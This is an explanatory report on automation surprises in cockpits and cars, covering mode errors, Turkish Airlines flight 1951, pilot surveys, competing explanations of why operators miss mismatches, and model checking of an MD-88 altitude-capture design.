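# Automation surprises in high-risk work: handoffs, provenance records and uncertainty displays

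## What an automation surprise is

An automation surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects an automated system to do and what it does. People usually notice it from the system's behaviour rather than its displays. For example, an airliner may fly through the altitude where the crew expected it to level off, or stay level past the point where its descent should have begun. A car may speed up when the driver expected it to coast. Most of the early research studied airline cockpits, but researchers have found the same pattern among physicians using computer-based equipment, and it also occurs in ordinary cars.

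*Automation* (2003), part of the design standard of the US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a human used to do. The operator is the person responsible for supervising that system and stepping in when needed. Pilots, plant operators and drivers are operators, and so is someone who uses an AI agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as search, messaging or file editing. A handoff is the transfer of a task, with responsibility for it, between people, between machines, or between a person and a machine. A handoff from the machine to the operator is called a takeover.

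Operators form expectations from a mental model, their working idea of how the system behaves and what it will do next. According to Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, pilots don't need to understand the engineering in detail, as long as they understand how the system and its surroundings affect each other.

### A mode error in a car

A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds to a given input or situation. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a universal remote control that operates a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. Someone watching a film gets a phone call and presses "mute", but nothing happens, because the remote is still in video recorder mode and "mute" works only in television mode. This is a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while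 the system is in another.

Unlike the remote control, a cruise control may change modes without anyone pressing a button, as Asaf Degani found while driving on a highway one rainy night. Traffic was moving at about 40 miles per hour, so he switched on the cruise control and pressed the "set speed" button. Some minutes later the rain stopped and the traffic sped up. He pressed the gas pedal, overriding the cruise control, and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit he had forgotten about the cruise control, and nothing in the car showed that it was still engaged. The exit ramp ran downhill, then uphill to a curve at a busy intersection. Degani took his foot off the pedal, meaning to coast down and take the turn slowly. When the car had slowed to just under 40, the cruise control resumed, and he lost control as the car sped into the intersection, where there were no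 other cars that late at night.

Andre and Degani describe car and driver together as a system with five states:

| Cruise control | Driver | How the system gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Controls the speed | Driver switches it off |
| On | Controls the speed | Driver switches it on |
| On, speed stored | Controls the speed | Driver brakes while it is engaged |
| On, speed stored, engaged | Overrides it with the gas pedal | Driver presses the pedal while it is holding the speed |
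| On, speed stored, engaged, active | Idle | Driver presses "set speed" or "resume", or the car slows to the stored speed after an override |

If the cruise control had been merely on, lifting the foot would have been the right action, because the car would have kept slowing down. During an override, however, the same action let the cruise control take over again at 40 miles per hour. This was an indirect mode change, in which the system changes mode without a command from the operator immediately before. It is the only automatic transition in the device. The table implies that touching the brake at the top of the ramp would have prevented the event.

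Degani apparently forgot the cruise control's state, but Andre and Degani also fault the display. They argue that to predict what a machine will do next, a person needs a correct model of its states and transitions, a way to sense the events that trigger a transition, and a way to keep track of the current state. They hold that a display should show the current state so that the driver need not remember it. In this car, the switches sat in the same position whether the cruise control was merely on or engaged and overridden. A driver who knew the device perfectly but didn't remember the last transition could not have told whether the car would keep slowing or pick up again at 40. Their own stipulation that the driver should not have to rely on memory at all is strict, but it seems more reasonable for a tired driver who has spent ten miles at a different speed at night.

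### Where the idea came from

Engineers and psychologists worried about such problems well before the problems had a name. In 1980, Wiener and Curry observed in *Flight-Deck Automation* that technology had made it feasible to automate many cockpit functions, and that the open question was which ones should be automated.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) made the most influential early argument, mainly about process plants. A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates everything possible and leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator must then monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

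Manual skill decays with disuse, so even an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring automation may struggle to take over, and will have to do so when something is already wrong with the plant. The operator may also not know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over suddenly has no time for this and has to act on very little information.

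Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. If a computer is used because it decides faster and with more data than a person can, no person can check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge's paper argues from existing studies and reports no new experiment. It does not write about "automation surprises", but it explains why an operator is so badly placed when one occurs.

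The surprises appeared in studies of pilots learning to fly a new generation of airliners. Wiener (1985), in *Human factors in cockpit automation*, followed crews moving from the traditional DC-9 to its more automated successor, the DC-9-80. Curry (1985), in *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology*, collected 102 usable questionnaires from Boeing 767 pilots at three airlines and grouped some of the answers under the heading "Points of Confusion or Surprise". Pilots wrote that the aircraft had turned the wrong way, that the autothrottle (the automatic control of engine power) had reconnected unexpectedly, and that the autopilot had switched modes when they had not selected anything. On at least four flights that Curry observed from the cockpit, the aircraft levelled off early with a sudden loss of thrust, although the pilots had already selected a higher altitude. This surprised both pilots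 each time. Curry warned that one could not tell from the brief written reports whether a malfunction, a wrong setting or a pilot's misunderstanding was to blame.

More than 86 per cent of Curry's respondents enjoyed flying the 767 more than older aircraft. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, likewise found Boeing 757 crews enthusiastic, with mixed feelings about workload and errors. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener wrote that pilots did less physical work but more planning and monitoring, and thought the findings probably applied to nuclear power, medicine and manufacturing too.

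The term was in use by the early 1990s. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected descriptions of "automation surprises" from experienced airline pilots. They also repeated Wiener's list of the most common questions on an automated flight deck (what is it doing, why is it doing that, what will it do next) and added a fourth, how the crew got into the present mode. Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) used the phrase as the title of a handbook chapter. In the same year, Andre and Degani called it common but ill-defined.

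In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) give a fuller account in which the surprise comes late. After a wrong input or an indirect mode change, the crew misunderstands what the system is set up to do, is doing and will do, possibly for a long time. The surprise comes when the aircraft's behaviour reveals the misunderstanding, and by then there may be too little time to recover.

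### The three conditions

Woods and Sarter conclude that surprise is most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator's mental model has gaps, and feedback about the system's present and future behaviour is weak. A surprise can happen without all three; for example, Degani's car could have surprised a driver who knew everything about cruise controls.

Automation acts without a command largely because it has become more capable. Early systems changed mode only when the operator entered something. The flight management system of a modern airliner, the computer that pilots program to fly a route, also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or to keep it out of an unsafe configuration. Sarter and Woods point out that the user of a simple device has to do something for a mode error to matter, but when a system carries out long sequences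 alone, failing to intervene is enough.

The best early evidence of gaps in mental models is a simulator experiment that Sarter and Woods ran with 20 airline pilots. During an aborted takeoff, 65 per cent of them did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Only four managed the automation without error, and one of those said he had only been following procedure. Some pilots could describe the active modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge at the time. When an air traffic instruction required them to leave the automatic approach mode quickly, most knew only one of the several ways to do it, and fourteen believed they could use at least one method that was inappropriate.

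Twenty pilots is a small group. A larger study suggests that the gaps concern particular behaviours of the system rather than reflecting general ignorance. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events, and the share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19 to 86 per cent depending on the event.

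Feedback can be weak even when the data is on display. Cockpits show the active modes in small text labels that pilots call mode annunciations, but these labels have poor observability, meaning that operators can't easily extract meaning from them. Woods and Sarter propose a demanding test of observability, which is whether displays help people notice more than they were specifically looking for. The mode labels fail that test. One pilot told the researchers that changes could always sneak in "unless you stare at it".

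*Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, 1999) links surprise to losing track of the autopilot's mode. Among the 562 Boeing 757 and 767 pilots who replied to the survey, those who agreed more strongly that they always know the mode tended to agree less that "there are still things that surprise me". This was the strongest negative correlation with the surprise statement. The data are self-reports from a fifth of the pilots surveyed, and they show only an association.

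The crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990 shows how the conditions combine. As Sarter and Woods reconstruct it, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Because the aircraft was within that range, the selection also switched it into a mode called "open descent". The engines went to idle, and the system held the target speed by descending steeply, regardless of any altitude limits in its program. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle. The pilot's command was for a new altitude, and the mode change was a side effect. Woods and Sarter classify such side effects as indirect mode changes because the system's internal logic produces them from an input meant for something else. The pilot apparently did not know about the 200-foot rule, or did not know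 that the aircraft was within that range, but this is an inference from what happened.

### Why "a breakdown of coordination"

Woods and Sarter call automation surprises breakdowns in coordination between people and machines. They reject the explanations that opposing parties tend to give after an accident like this, with one blaming the crew and the other the automation. They cite a 1997 presentation in which Airbus attributed crashes of "trouble free aircraft" to misuse of automation and complained about human factors specialists who were against automation as such.

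Their argument is clearest for mode errors. A mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the current mode and a system that treats the same input differently in different modes, so attributing it to the human or the machine alone leaves out half the cause.

The diagnosis also affects the remedy. If the diagnosis is human error, the remedies are retraining, more procedures or dismissing the pilot, and the next crew faces the same modes and mode labels. If the diagnosis is too much automation, the remedy is to remove some, but the amount of automation does not by itself determine whether crews are surprised. Airliners automate both horizontal and vertical navigation, and Woods and Sarter praise the moving map that shows the horizontal path and where it leads. They report no equally good display for the vertical path, where crews needed one more. They also do not want to shift the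 blame from pilots to designers, who work under pressures of cost, compatibility and customer demand. In their view, an accident has several contributors, each necessary but none sufficient alone.

"Coordination" is an interpretation of the evidence that no single experiment establishes, but it has some independent support. *Models of Automation Surprise* reports a field study that compared two accounts, one focused on how an individual's thinking compares with a norm, the other on how people make sense of a situation together with their equipment. The data fitted the sensemaking account well.

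### Three design responses

Constraints on handoffs limit which actions the system or the operator may take and set when control must pass between them. They mainly address systems that act without a command. Provenance records show where information or an action came from, what was done to it, by whom or what, and when. They mainly address gaps in the operator's mental model, because the operator can use them to find out why the system did what it did. Uncertainty displays show how likely the system is to be wrong about the current case or unable to handle it, and they mainly address weak feedback.

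This report uses this pairing for convenience. The three responses developed separately, and no established method combines them. They also overlap, since a provenance record is a kind of feedback, and an operator who sees when a system is uncertain may understand it better. Sarter and Woods's 1993 report discusses early ideas similar to two of the responses: "forcing functions" that block an action until the user has corrected a problem, and "history" displays that trace what the automation has done and will do. Sarter and Woods had doubts about forcing functions because a system that couldn't infer what the pilot intended would have to question almost every action, and would interrupt at the wrong times.

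## Finding out why a surprise happened

To explain a surprise, an investigator has to work out what the system was doing, what the operator could see and what the operator expected. Putting all three on one timeline shows when the system's behavior began to differ from what the operator expected, and how long the operator then had to notice. Recorders usually capture what the system did, but the investigator has to infer what the operator expected.

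*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) lists five questions that Barnhart and colleagues proposed in 1975 for use after any accident or incident. Did the pilot get all the necessary information, correct and in a form they could take in quickly enough? Did they evaluate it properly, form an accurate picture of the aircraft's state, choose the safest option and carry it out effectively? These questions can expose a misleading display, but none covers what the pilot had learned to expect, which explains much of the following accident.

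### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed just short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), written for the Dutch Safety Board, reconstructs the crew's last ten minutes from the voice and flight data recordings and compares them with Boeing's manuals and training material.

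Three pilots were in the cockpit. The captain, who had almost 11,000 hours on the 737, was instructing a first officer on his 17th flight in that type of aircraft. A safety pilot sat behind them because the first officer was still in training.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, and the left one was faulty. The first sign was a horn that sounded at 8,000 feet at 09:15:06 (all times are UTC, an hour behind local time). The horn warns pilots who are about to land without the wheels down, so it made no sense at that height. The captain said "Radio altimeter", but nothing in the crew's manual linked the horn to a faulty altimeter.

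The first officer was flying with the right autopilot, which took its commands from the right flight control computer. The autothrottle always used the height reading from the left radio altimeter, whichever autopilot was on, and 737s of this age did not compare the left and right readings. Dekker found neither fact in the manuals or training available to pilots. According to Boeing's operating manual, each of the two flight control computers had its own independent radio altimeter, so a pilot could reasonably conclude that a fault in the left altimeter did not matter while the right autopilot was on.

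Air traffic control turned the aircraft towards the runway late and kept it at 2,000 feet. This left it above the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the normal descent path, so the crew had to descend and slow down at the same time. At 09:24:13 they selected a descent mode called "vertical speed". A second later the autothrottle pulled the thrust levers back to idle, and the mode label on the display changed to "RETARD".

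The crew wanted idle thrust, but the 737 has two idle-thrust modes labelled "retard". "Retard descent" reduces thrust for a descent and normally switches to a mode that keeps the aircraft from slowing below its minimum speed. "Retard flare" is for the last moments of an automatic landing. It keeps the engines at idle regardless of speed, and pulls the thrust levers back if a pilot pushes them forward.

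The autothrottle entered retard flare because three conditions were met: its height reading was minus 7 feet, below the 2,000-foot threshold; the flaps were extended more than 12.5 degrees; and the aircraft was no longer in altitude hold. The crew had ended altitude hold by selecting vertical speed, so their own command met the last condition for an indirect mode change. The autopilot, using the correct height from the right altimeter, kept flying the approach.

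| Time | What the automation did | What the crew could see or hear | What the crew probably expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:24:14 | Autothrottle entered retard flare and held the engines at idle | "RETARD"; the aircraft descending | Idle thrust for a steep descent |
| 09:24:36 | Autothrottle stayed in retard flare | A height of minus 8 feet on the captain's display; the safety pilot reporting an altimeter failure | A fault with no effect on the approach |
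| 09:25:04 | Autothrottle stayed in retard flare | 1,000 feet; 160 knots, the correct speed for the flaps then set | A further slowing to 144 knots once the flaps were fully out |
| About 09:25:20 | Speed fell below 144 knots; autopilot raised the nose to stay on the glideslope | Speed still falling; "RETARD" still showing | Autothrottle adding power to hold 144 knots |
| 09:25:48 | Stick shaker vibrated the control columns to warn of a stall | The vibration, at just over 400 feet | Full power when a pilot pushed the levers forward |

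The mode was wrong from 09:24:14, but the aircraft did what the crew wanted and expected for about 70 seconds, until its speed dropped below 144 knots. The stick shaker started about half a minute later, 14 seconds before impact. When a pilot pushed the thrust levers forward, they went halfway and then returned to idle because the autothrottle was still engaged. The crew disconnected it at 09:25:51 and set full power, but the aircraft was too low to recover.

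To catch the problem before the stick shaker activated, the crew would have had to notice that the speed had not stopped falling or that the label had not changed. Dekker argues that people are poor at noticing when something fails to happen, especially when the system has so far done what they expected. The crew were also busy with the landing checklist, which drew their eyes to the flap lever, the speedbrake, the landing gear lights and the light switches. By the time the safety pilot had finished telling the cabin crew to sit down, the aircraft was at 500 feet and its speed was about 110 knots.

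The table's last column is the least certain, because Dekker infers most of it from manuals and training. The crew pushed the levers forward without first disconnecting the autothrottle, which suggests they did not know what mode it was in and is the best evidence from their own actions. Dekker also suggests they may have chosen the right-hand autopilot to protect the flight from the faulty altimeter. However, 75 seconds before the mode change, someone had tried to engage the left-hand autopilot as well, which was the airline's standard procedure. A crew trying to avoid the left-hand equipment would probably not have done that. They may instead have assumed the fault did not matter.

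The display did show one clue, the autothrottle label "RETARD". Selecting vertical speed normally produces "MCP SPD" instead. Dekker thinks a pilot on his 17th flight was unlikely to have this knowledge ready, but that explanation is less convincing for a captain with thousands of hours on the aircraft.

### Hindsight and "going sour" accidents

Hindsight bias makes the falling speed of flight 1951 look impossible to miss to anyone who knows how the flight ended. Dekker says that knowing the outcome reduces a crowded situation to a single choice between seeing the critical data and not seeing it. He distinguishes data that were physically available from data that people could have observed, given the display, their other tasks and what they knew. The airspeed was available throughout, but saying that the three pilots should have watched it does not explain why they didn't.

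An investigator can reduce this bias by following events in the order they reached the crew, along with everything else that needed the crew's attention. Dekker accepts that the evidence will never fully settle why people acted as they did, and aims for the most plausible account. But an investigator determined to show that every action made sense can usually find a story in which it did. It helps to check each supposed expectation against something the crew said or did, such as their attempt to engage the left autopilot.

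Hindsight also affects where an investigation stops. According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, the search for causes tends to end with the people closest to the accident. Gawron reproduces the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding on the crash of an Asiana Boeing 777 at San Francisco in 2013. The Board gave as the probable cause that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, monitored speed poorly and were late to abandon the approach. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, and their inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, as contributing factors. Dekker's account of flight 1951 includes similar factors but gives much more weight to the documents and the design.

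Woods and Sarter use the term "going sour" for accidents in which an apparently minor event starts a situation that is recoverable in principle, but people and automation together make it dangerous through a series of actions, omissions and misunderstandings. The idea came from research on incidents in operating rooms. Woods and Sarter suggest identifying such cases by checking whether reviewers who know the outcome ask why nobody put the available data together. Flight 1951 easily meets this test, since the altimeter fault was minor and the crew had talked about it. But because the test only shows how an accident looks afterwards, it can't establish that the crew had a realistic chance of putting the data together at the time.

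Such accidents are rare, according to Woods and Sarter, because skilled people usually interrupt the sequence and because several things have to go wrong together. As a situation becomes more unusual or moves faster, it requires more monitoring and communication, so automation that is awkward to use adds work when its operators are least able to take it on. A review can always find many points where a small change would have prevented the accident. Woods and Sarter warn against fixing only those points, for example by revising a checklist or issuing a bulletin, when the underlying problem is the complexity of the whole system.

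### How often surprises happen

Most surprises end harmlessly. *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that a pilot has about three surprises a year. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so this is very roughly one surprise per hundred flights. Fewer than 10 per cent of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one caused damage. The paper also estimated that each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight control modes and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

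The survey counted trivial surprises as well as serious ones. It asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and one described being surprised for a fraction of a second by behaviour he or she understood. But pilots could not report mismatches they never noticed. Gawron quotes a similar caution from the FAA's 1996 review of cockpit automation, in which lack of mode awareness was a factor in only 6 per cent of reports. The reviewers thought the figure might be low because it is hard to report something one is unaware of.

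The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers advising the FAA, reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world. It also examined 734 incident reports submitted in the United States between 2001 and 2007, and summaries of observations on 9,155 normal flights. In 27 per cent of the accidents, pilots had selected a wrong mode or failed to select a necessary one. In roughly a quarter they had been overconfident in the automation, and in more than half they had been "out of the control loop", meaning too detached from the flying to take over when necessary.

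These percentages do not measure how often automation causes accidents. The group chose accidents that involved managing the flight path, and it warned that its figures were not rates of occurrence. It also classified the original investigators' written findings and did not reanalyse the evidence, so a label such as "overconfidence" reflects the investigators' judgement, including any hindsight bias.

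The observations of normal flights are useful because the observers did not select the flights for a bad outcome. Pilots' use of modes contributed to more than 40 per cent of the poor or marginal ratings for use of automation in climb and descent. Making the required mode callouts and cross-checks did not fully protect crews from confusion. The crews who avoided it worked out beforehand what a mode would do and briefed each other in more detail than the rules required.

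### Two explanations

Researchers disagree about why operators don't notice a mismatch sooner. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that the problem starts with too much trust. An operator who has seen automation work well becomes complacent and pays less attention to it. Automation bias is a related tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing the information oneself. Unless something contradicts the operator's trust, the carelessness grows and the operator loses track of the situation.

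*Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) explains surprise in terms of expectations. Sensemaking means continuously fitting what one observes into a "frame", a working idea of what is going on. People look for what the frame makes relevant and can easily miss the rest. A surprise occurs when an observation no longer fits, and the operator then has to repair the frame or find another.

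Rankin and colleagues interviewed 20 pilots and collected 48 examples of surprises. In one, a first officer saw a warning of unequal fuel in the two wing tanks, concluded that there was a leak and started the leak checklist. The captain returned to the cockpit and agreed. They looked for evidence of a leak and shut down a healthy engine, without noticing that the fuller tank still held as much fuel as before take-off. The real fault was a damaged valve between the tanks.

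The most common difficulty in the interviews was too much data or conflicting data. One captain received a warning that the airspeed sensors disagreed, although the speed indicators all matched. The autothrottle then added power during the descent and the aircraft began to climb, so the captain disconnected the automation and flew by hand. He estimated that the confusion lasted three or four minutes.

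These cases show what re-framing is like in practice, but they do not test the theory. Rankin and colleagues used sensemaking concepts to interpret the interviews from the start, and treated the pilots' memories as approximate accounts from which to form hypotheses. Flight 1951 doesn't test the theory either, because the recordings are compatible with two explanations. The crew may have watched the speed too little because they trusted the autothrottle, or the falling speed may have fitted their idea of the approach until it was too late.

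### Testing the explanations

*Models of Automation Surprise*, which Robert de Boer wrote with Dekker, used answers from the Dutch survey to compare the two. De Boer and Dekker derived three pairs of predictions:

| Question | Complacency and automation bias | Sensemaking | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust fall after the surprise? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change; 9% reported a large fall |
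| Who or what revealed it? | An alert or a colleague | Often the pilot | 89% noticed it themselves; 7% had an alert; 5% heard from the other pilot |
| What caused it? | Too much trust and poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation in that context | 63% named a system malfunction, among other causes |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that sensemaking fits better on all three points. The results count against the simple view that pilots trust the automation blindly until it fails, but the comparison is weaker than it looks.

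All the answers are self-reported from memory. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots may more easily remember events that turned out well, or may protect their self-esteem by recalling that they solved the problem themselves. The question also asked about a surprise the pilot had personally exclaimed at, which may favour surprises that the pilot was first to notice. In the fatal case of flight 1951, an alert revealed the problem.

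Stated trust may also be the wrong thing to measure. De Boer and Dekker note that researchers have found no strong link between how much people say they trust automation and how poorly they monitor it. If so, a pilot could monitor badly and still report no change in trust. The statistical tests do not help much in choosing between the two explanations, because they show only that the answers were not spread evenly across the options, and neither explanation predicted an even spread.

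The question about causes is the most doubtful of the three. De Boer and Dekker count the "system malfunction" answers as signs of poor understanding, reasoning that certified aircraft systems rarely break and that a pilot who misunderstands a system may think it has malfunctioned. That is plausible for some answers, but the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that crews had to deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20 per cent of normal flights. Many of these may have been minor or unrelated to the automation, but they make it risky to treat nearly every reported malfunction as a misunderstanding. The two can also occur together, as on Flight 1951, which involved a broken altimeter and a misunderstanding of what depended on it.

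Without that reinterpretation, the pilots' answers support the explanations almost equally. Pilots named too much trust or complacency 38 times. De Boer and Dekker give this as 12 per cent, which is a share of the 315 reasons the pilots gave, whereas the 63 per cent for malfunctions is a share of the 180 surprises. Too much trust comes to 21 per cent of surprises, compared with 19 per cent for lack of knowledge about aircraft systems, which is apparently also a share of surprises. When asked how often each factor plays a part in surprises generally, on a scale from 1 to 6, pilots gave lack of knowledge an average of 3.1 and too much trust 2.9.

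The accident evidence is also mixed. Rankin and colleagues cite the working group's finding that insufficient knowledge of the automation was a factor in more than a third of the accidents and serious incidents, but the group also found overconfidence in about a quarter of them. Sensemaking still seems the better general account because it explains how attentive people can miss something that doesn't fit their expectations, but the survey does not rule out complacency as a cause of some surprises.

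### What each explanation implies for prevention

If complacency is the main problem, the remedy is to change how operators monitor the automation. Parasuraman and Manzey want to make users more resilient to complacency and automation bias, chiefly through training. De Boer and Dekker infer that alerts and a second crew member should also help, because they can point out contradictory evidence that a complacent operator isn't looking for.

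If the main problem is sensemaking, operators need practice at recognising that their understanding of the situation is wrong and forming a new one. Rankin and colleagues recommend training with ambiguous and conflicting information. They cite an experiment by Casner and colleagues in which pilots responded well to abnormal events presented as they are in routine training, but failed to recognise similar events in a different context. De Boer and Dekker add that designers may need to change the automation itself so that operators can form a correct mental model of it. The working group recommended better training and procedures for mode awareness in the near term, and fewer, simpler modes with better feedback in the longer term.

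The two approaches lead to different responses to flight 1951. Dekker says the manufacturer's recommendations after the crash in effect told crews to mistrust the automation, watch it more closely and intervene earlier. He objects that a single faulty altimeter could still cause the same failure. A response based on sensemaking would be to teach pilots which altimeter supplies the autothrottle and give the landing mode its own label. Having the autothrottle compare the two altimeters before it acts on either is a reasonable precaution under both approaches, because its value does not depend on why the crew missed the falling speed.

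## Searching a design for surprises before it is used

A designer can look for mismatches between a system and its operators before anyone uses the system. The method compares two descriptions, one of what the system does and one of what a reasonable operator would believe it does. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, had a computer make the comparison. The procedure has four steps:

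1. List the system's modes and every transition between them, with the event that triggers each transition.
2. Write down what a reasonable operator would believe about the same events, using manuals, training material or the advice of human factors specialists.
3. Run both descriptions over every possible sequence of events.
4. Inspect each sequence in which the descriptions disagree, and decide whether to change the system, its display or the training.

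Each description is a state machine, a list of the states something can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. The table of Degani's car and driver is a small example. An invariant is a condition that should be true in every state the machine can reach, such as "the driver believes the cruise control is engaged exactly when it is engaged".

In model checking, a program visits every reachable state and tests the invariant in each. Sequences of events may be endless, but if the number of states is finite, the program can stop following a sequence once it returns to a state it has already examined. When the invariant fails, the program prints an error trace, which lists the events that led to the failure.

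### The MD-88 altitude capture

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer reported the event, one of five altitude deviations in the study.

The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode it climbs at a set rate, in IAS (indicated airspeed) mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant, and in altitude hold it stays level. The pilot can also arm the altitude capture, which makes the aircraft stop climbing at a selected altitude. Close to that altitude, the autopilot enters a fourth pitch mode, ALT CAP, to level off smoothly. Entering ALT CAP disarms the capture.

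The crew had levelled at 2,100 feet after a missed approach when air traffic control cleared them to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet, which armed the altitude capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, the captain switched to IAS mode. Three seconds later the autopilot entered ALT CAP by itself, and a tenth of a second after that the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This switched the autopilot from ALT CAP back to vertical speed mode, with the capture no longer armed. At 5,000 feet the captain said "Oops, it didn't arm" and pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled at about 5,500 feet.

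*Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a slide, describes a pilot who wanted a gentler level-off and looked at the mode display before reaching for the wheel. The mode changed after the pilot looked but before the pilot touched the wheel. The capture had armed earlier, and the only sign that it was now off was a blank window on the mode display.

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables. `pitch_mode` is `vert_speed`, `ias`, `alt_cap` or `alt_hold`, and `capture_armed` is true or false. Four rules change them:

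- Selecting vertical speed, IAS or altitude hold changes `pitch_mode` and nothing else.
- Pressing the capture button arms the capture, or disarms it if it is already armed.
- Nearing the selected altitude with the capture armed changes `pitch_mode` to `alt_cap` and disarms the capture.
- Reaching the altitude in `alt_cap`, or with the capture armed, changes `pitch_mode` to `alt_hold` and leaves the capture disarmed.

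In the pilot's simpler model, an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot presses the button again. A third variable, `ideal_capture`, records this belief. The model leaves out ALT CAP, but this need not cause trouble, because a pilot can reasonably treat it as a detail of how the autopilot levels off.

The real aircraft will stop at the selected altitude if the capture is armed or if ALT CAP is already levelling it off. The belief is therefore correct when this invariant holds:

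`ideal_capture = (capture_armed OR pitch_mode = alt_cap)`

Three events are enough to break it:

| Event | `pitch_mode` | `capture_armed` | `ideal_capture` | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `vert_speed` | false | false | Holds |
| Pilot arms the capture | `vert_speed` | true | true | Holds |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | `alt_cap` | false | true | Holds |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | `vert_speed` | false | true | Broken |

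Murφ, a state exploration program from Stanford University, found this trace in 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. The trace ends when the captain turns the wheel, but the captain noticed nothing until the aircraft passed 5,000 feet. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, point out that such delays are normal, because a system and a person's model of it can be in different modes for some time before their behaviour differs.

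### Repairing the design

In *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, Leveson and Palmer (1997) had already analysed the event by another method. According to Rushby, their fix was to keep the capture armed during ALT CAP and disarm it only when the autopilot enters altitude hold.

Rushby made these changes and ran the program again. It found a second trace, in which the pilot arms the capture and then selects altitude hold during the climb. Selecting altitude hold disarms the capture in the repaired autopilot, but the pilot still believes it is armed. Rushby found the same problem in Leveson and Palmer's specification. He changed the design so that altitude hold only suspends the capture, which becomes active again when the pilot resumes the climb.

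This version produced a third trace. The pilot arms the capture, the aircraft enters ALT CAP, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. The button disarms the capture, but the aircraft continues to level off because it is still in ALT CAP. Rushby saw no obvious best solution and chose a simple one, making the autopilot ignore the button during ALT CAP. Murφ then explored seven states and reported no errors. The states were three pitch modes with the capture either armed or disarmed, plus ALT CAP with the capture armed.

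The last repair is less satisfactory than the clean result suggests. Rushby blocked the button in both descriptions, so pressing it during ALT CAP changes neither the autopilot nor the pilot's belief. A pilot who did not know about the block would think that pressing the button had cancelled the capture, and would be surprised when the aircraft levelled off. The program could not find this surprise because the description of the pilot already included the new rule.

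Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can flip `ideal_capture` at any moment, and the invariant then failed in many ways. He next added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and a pilot who checks it before every action. He also relaxed the test, so that the pilot's belief had to be correct only immediately after the pilot's own actions. With these changes, Murφ found no errors. However, the model treats checking the light and pressing the control as a single step, so nothing can change between them, whereas in Palmer's event the mode changed in that gap.

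### An autopilot no pilot could predict

Rushby first presented the MD-88 analysis at a workshop in 1999. He later examined a different autopilot, in wide commercial use, in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (2001). Suppose the aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet and enters its capture mode at 25,000. At 26,000 feet the pilot selects a new altitude:

| New altitude | What the aircraft does |
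|---|---|
| 26,500 feet | Climbs to it and levels off |
| 25,500 feet | Descends to it and levels off |
| 24,500 feet | Climbs without limit |

The autopilot compares the new altitude with the altitude at which it entered capture mode. If the new altitude lies beyond that point in the direction of travel, the aircraft flies to it. Otherwise the autopilot returns to vertical speed mode with no limit on the climb.

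A pilot who has seen only the first two cases might conclude that the aircraft always goes to the selected altitude. Murφ found the third case, which had happened to a real crew in 1989. The crew were climbing through 26,500 feet towards 27,000 when air traffic control told them to descend to 24,000. They selected 24,000, but the aircraft kept climbing slowly, and neither pilot noticed until it was at 28,500 feet and a controller asked for their altitude.

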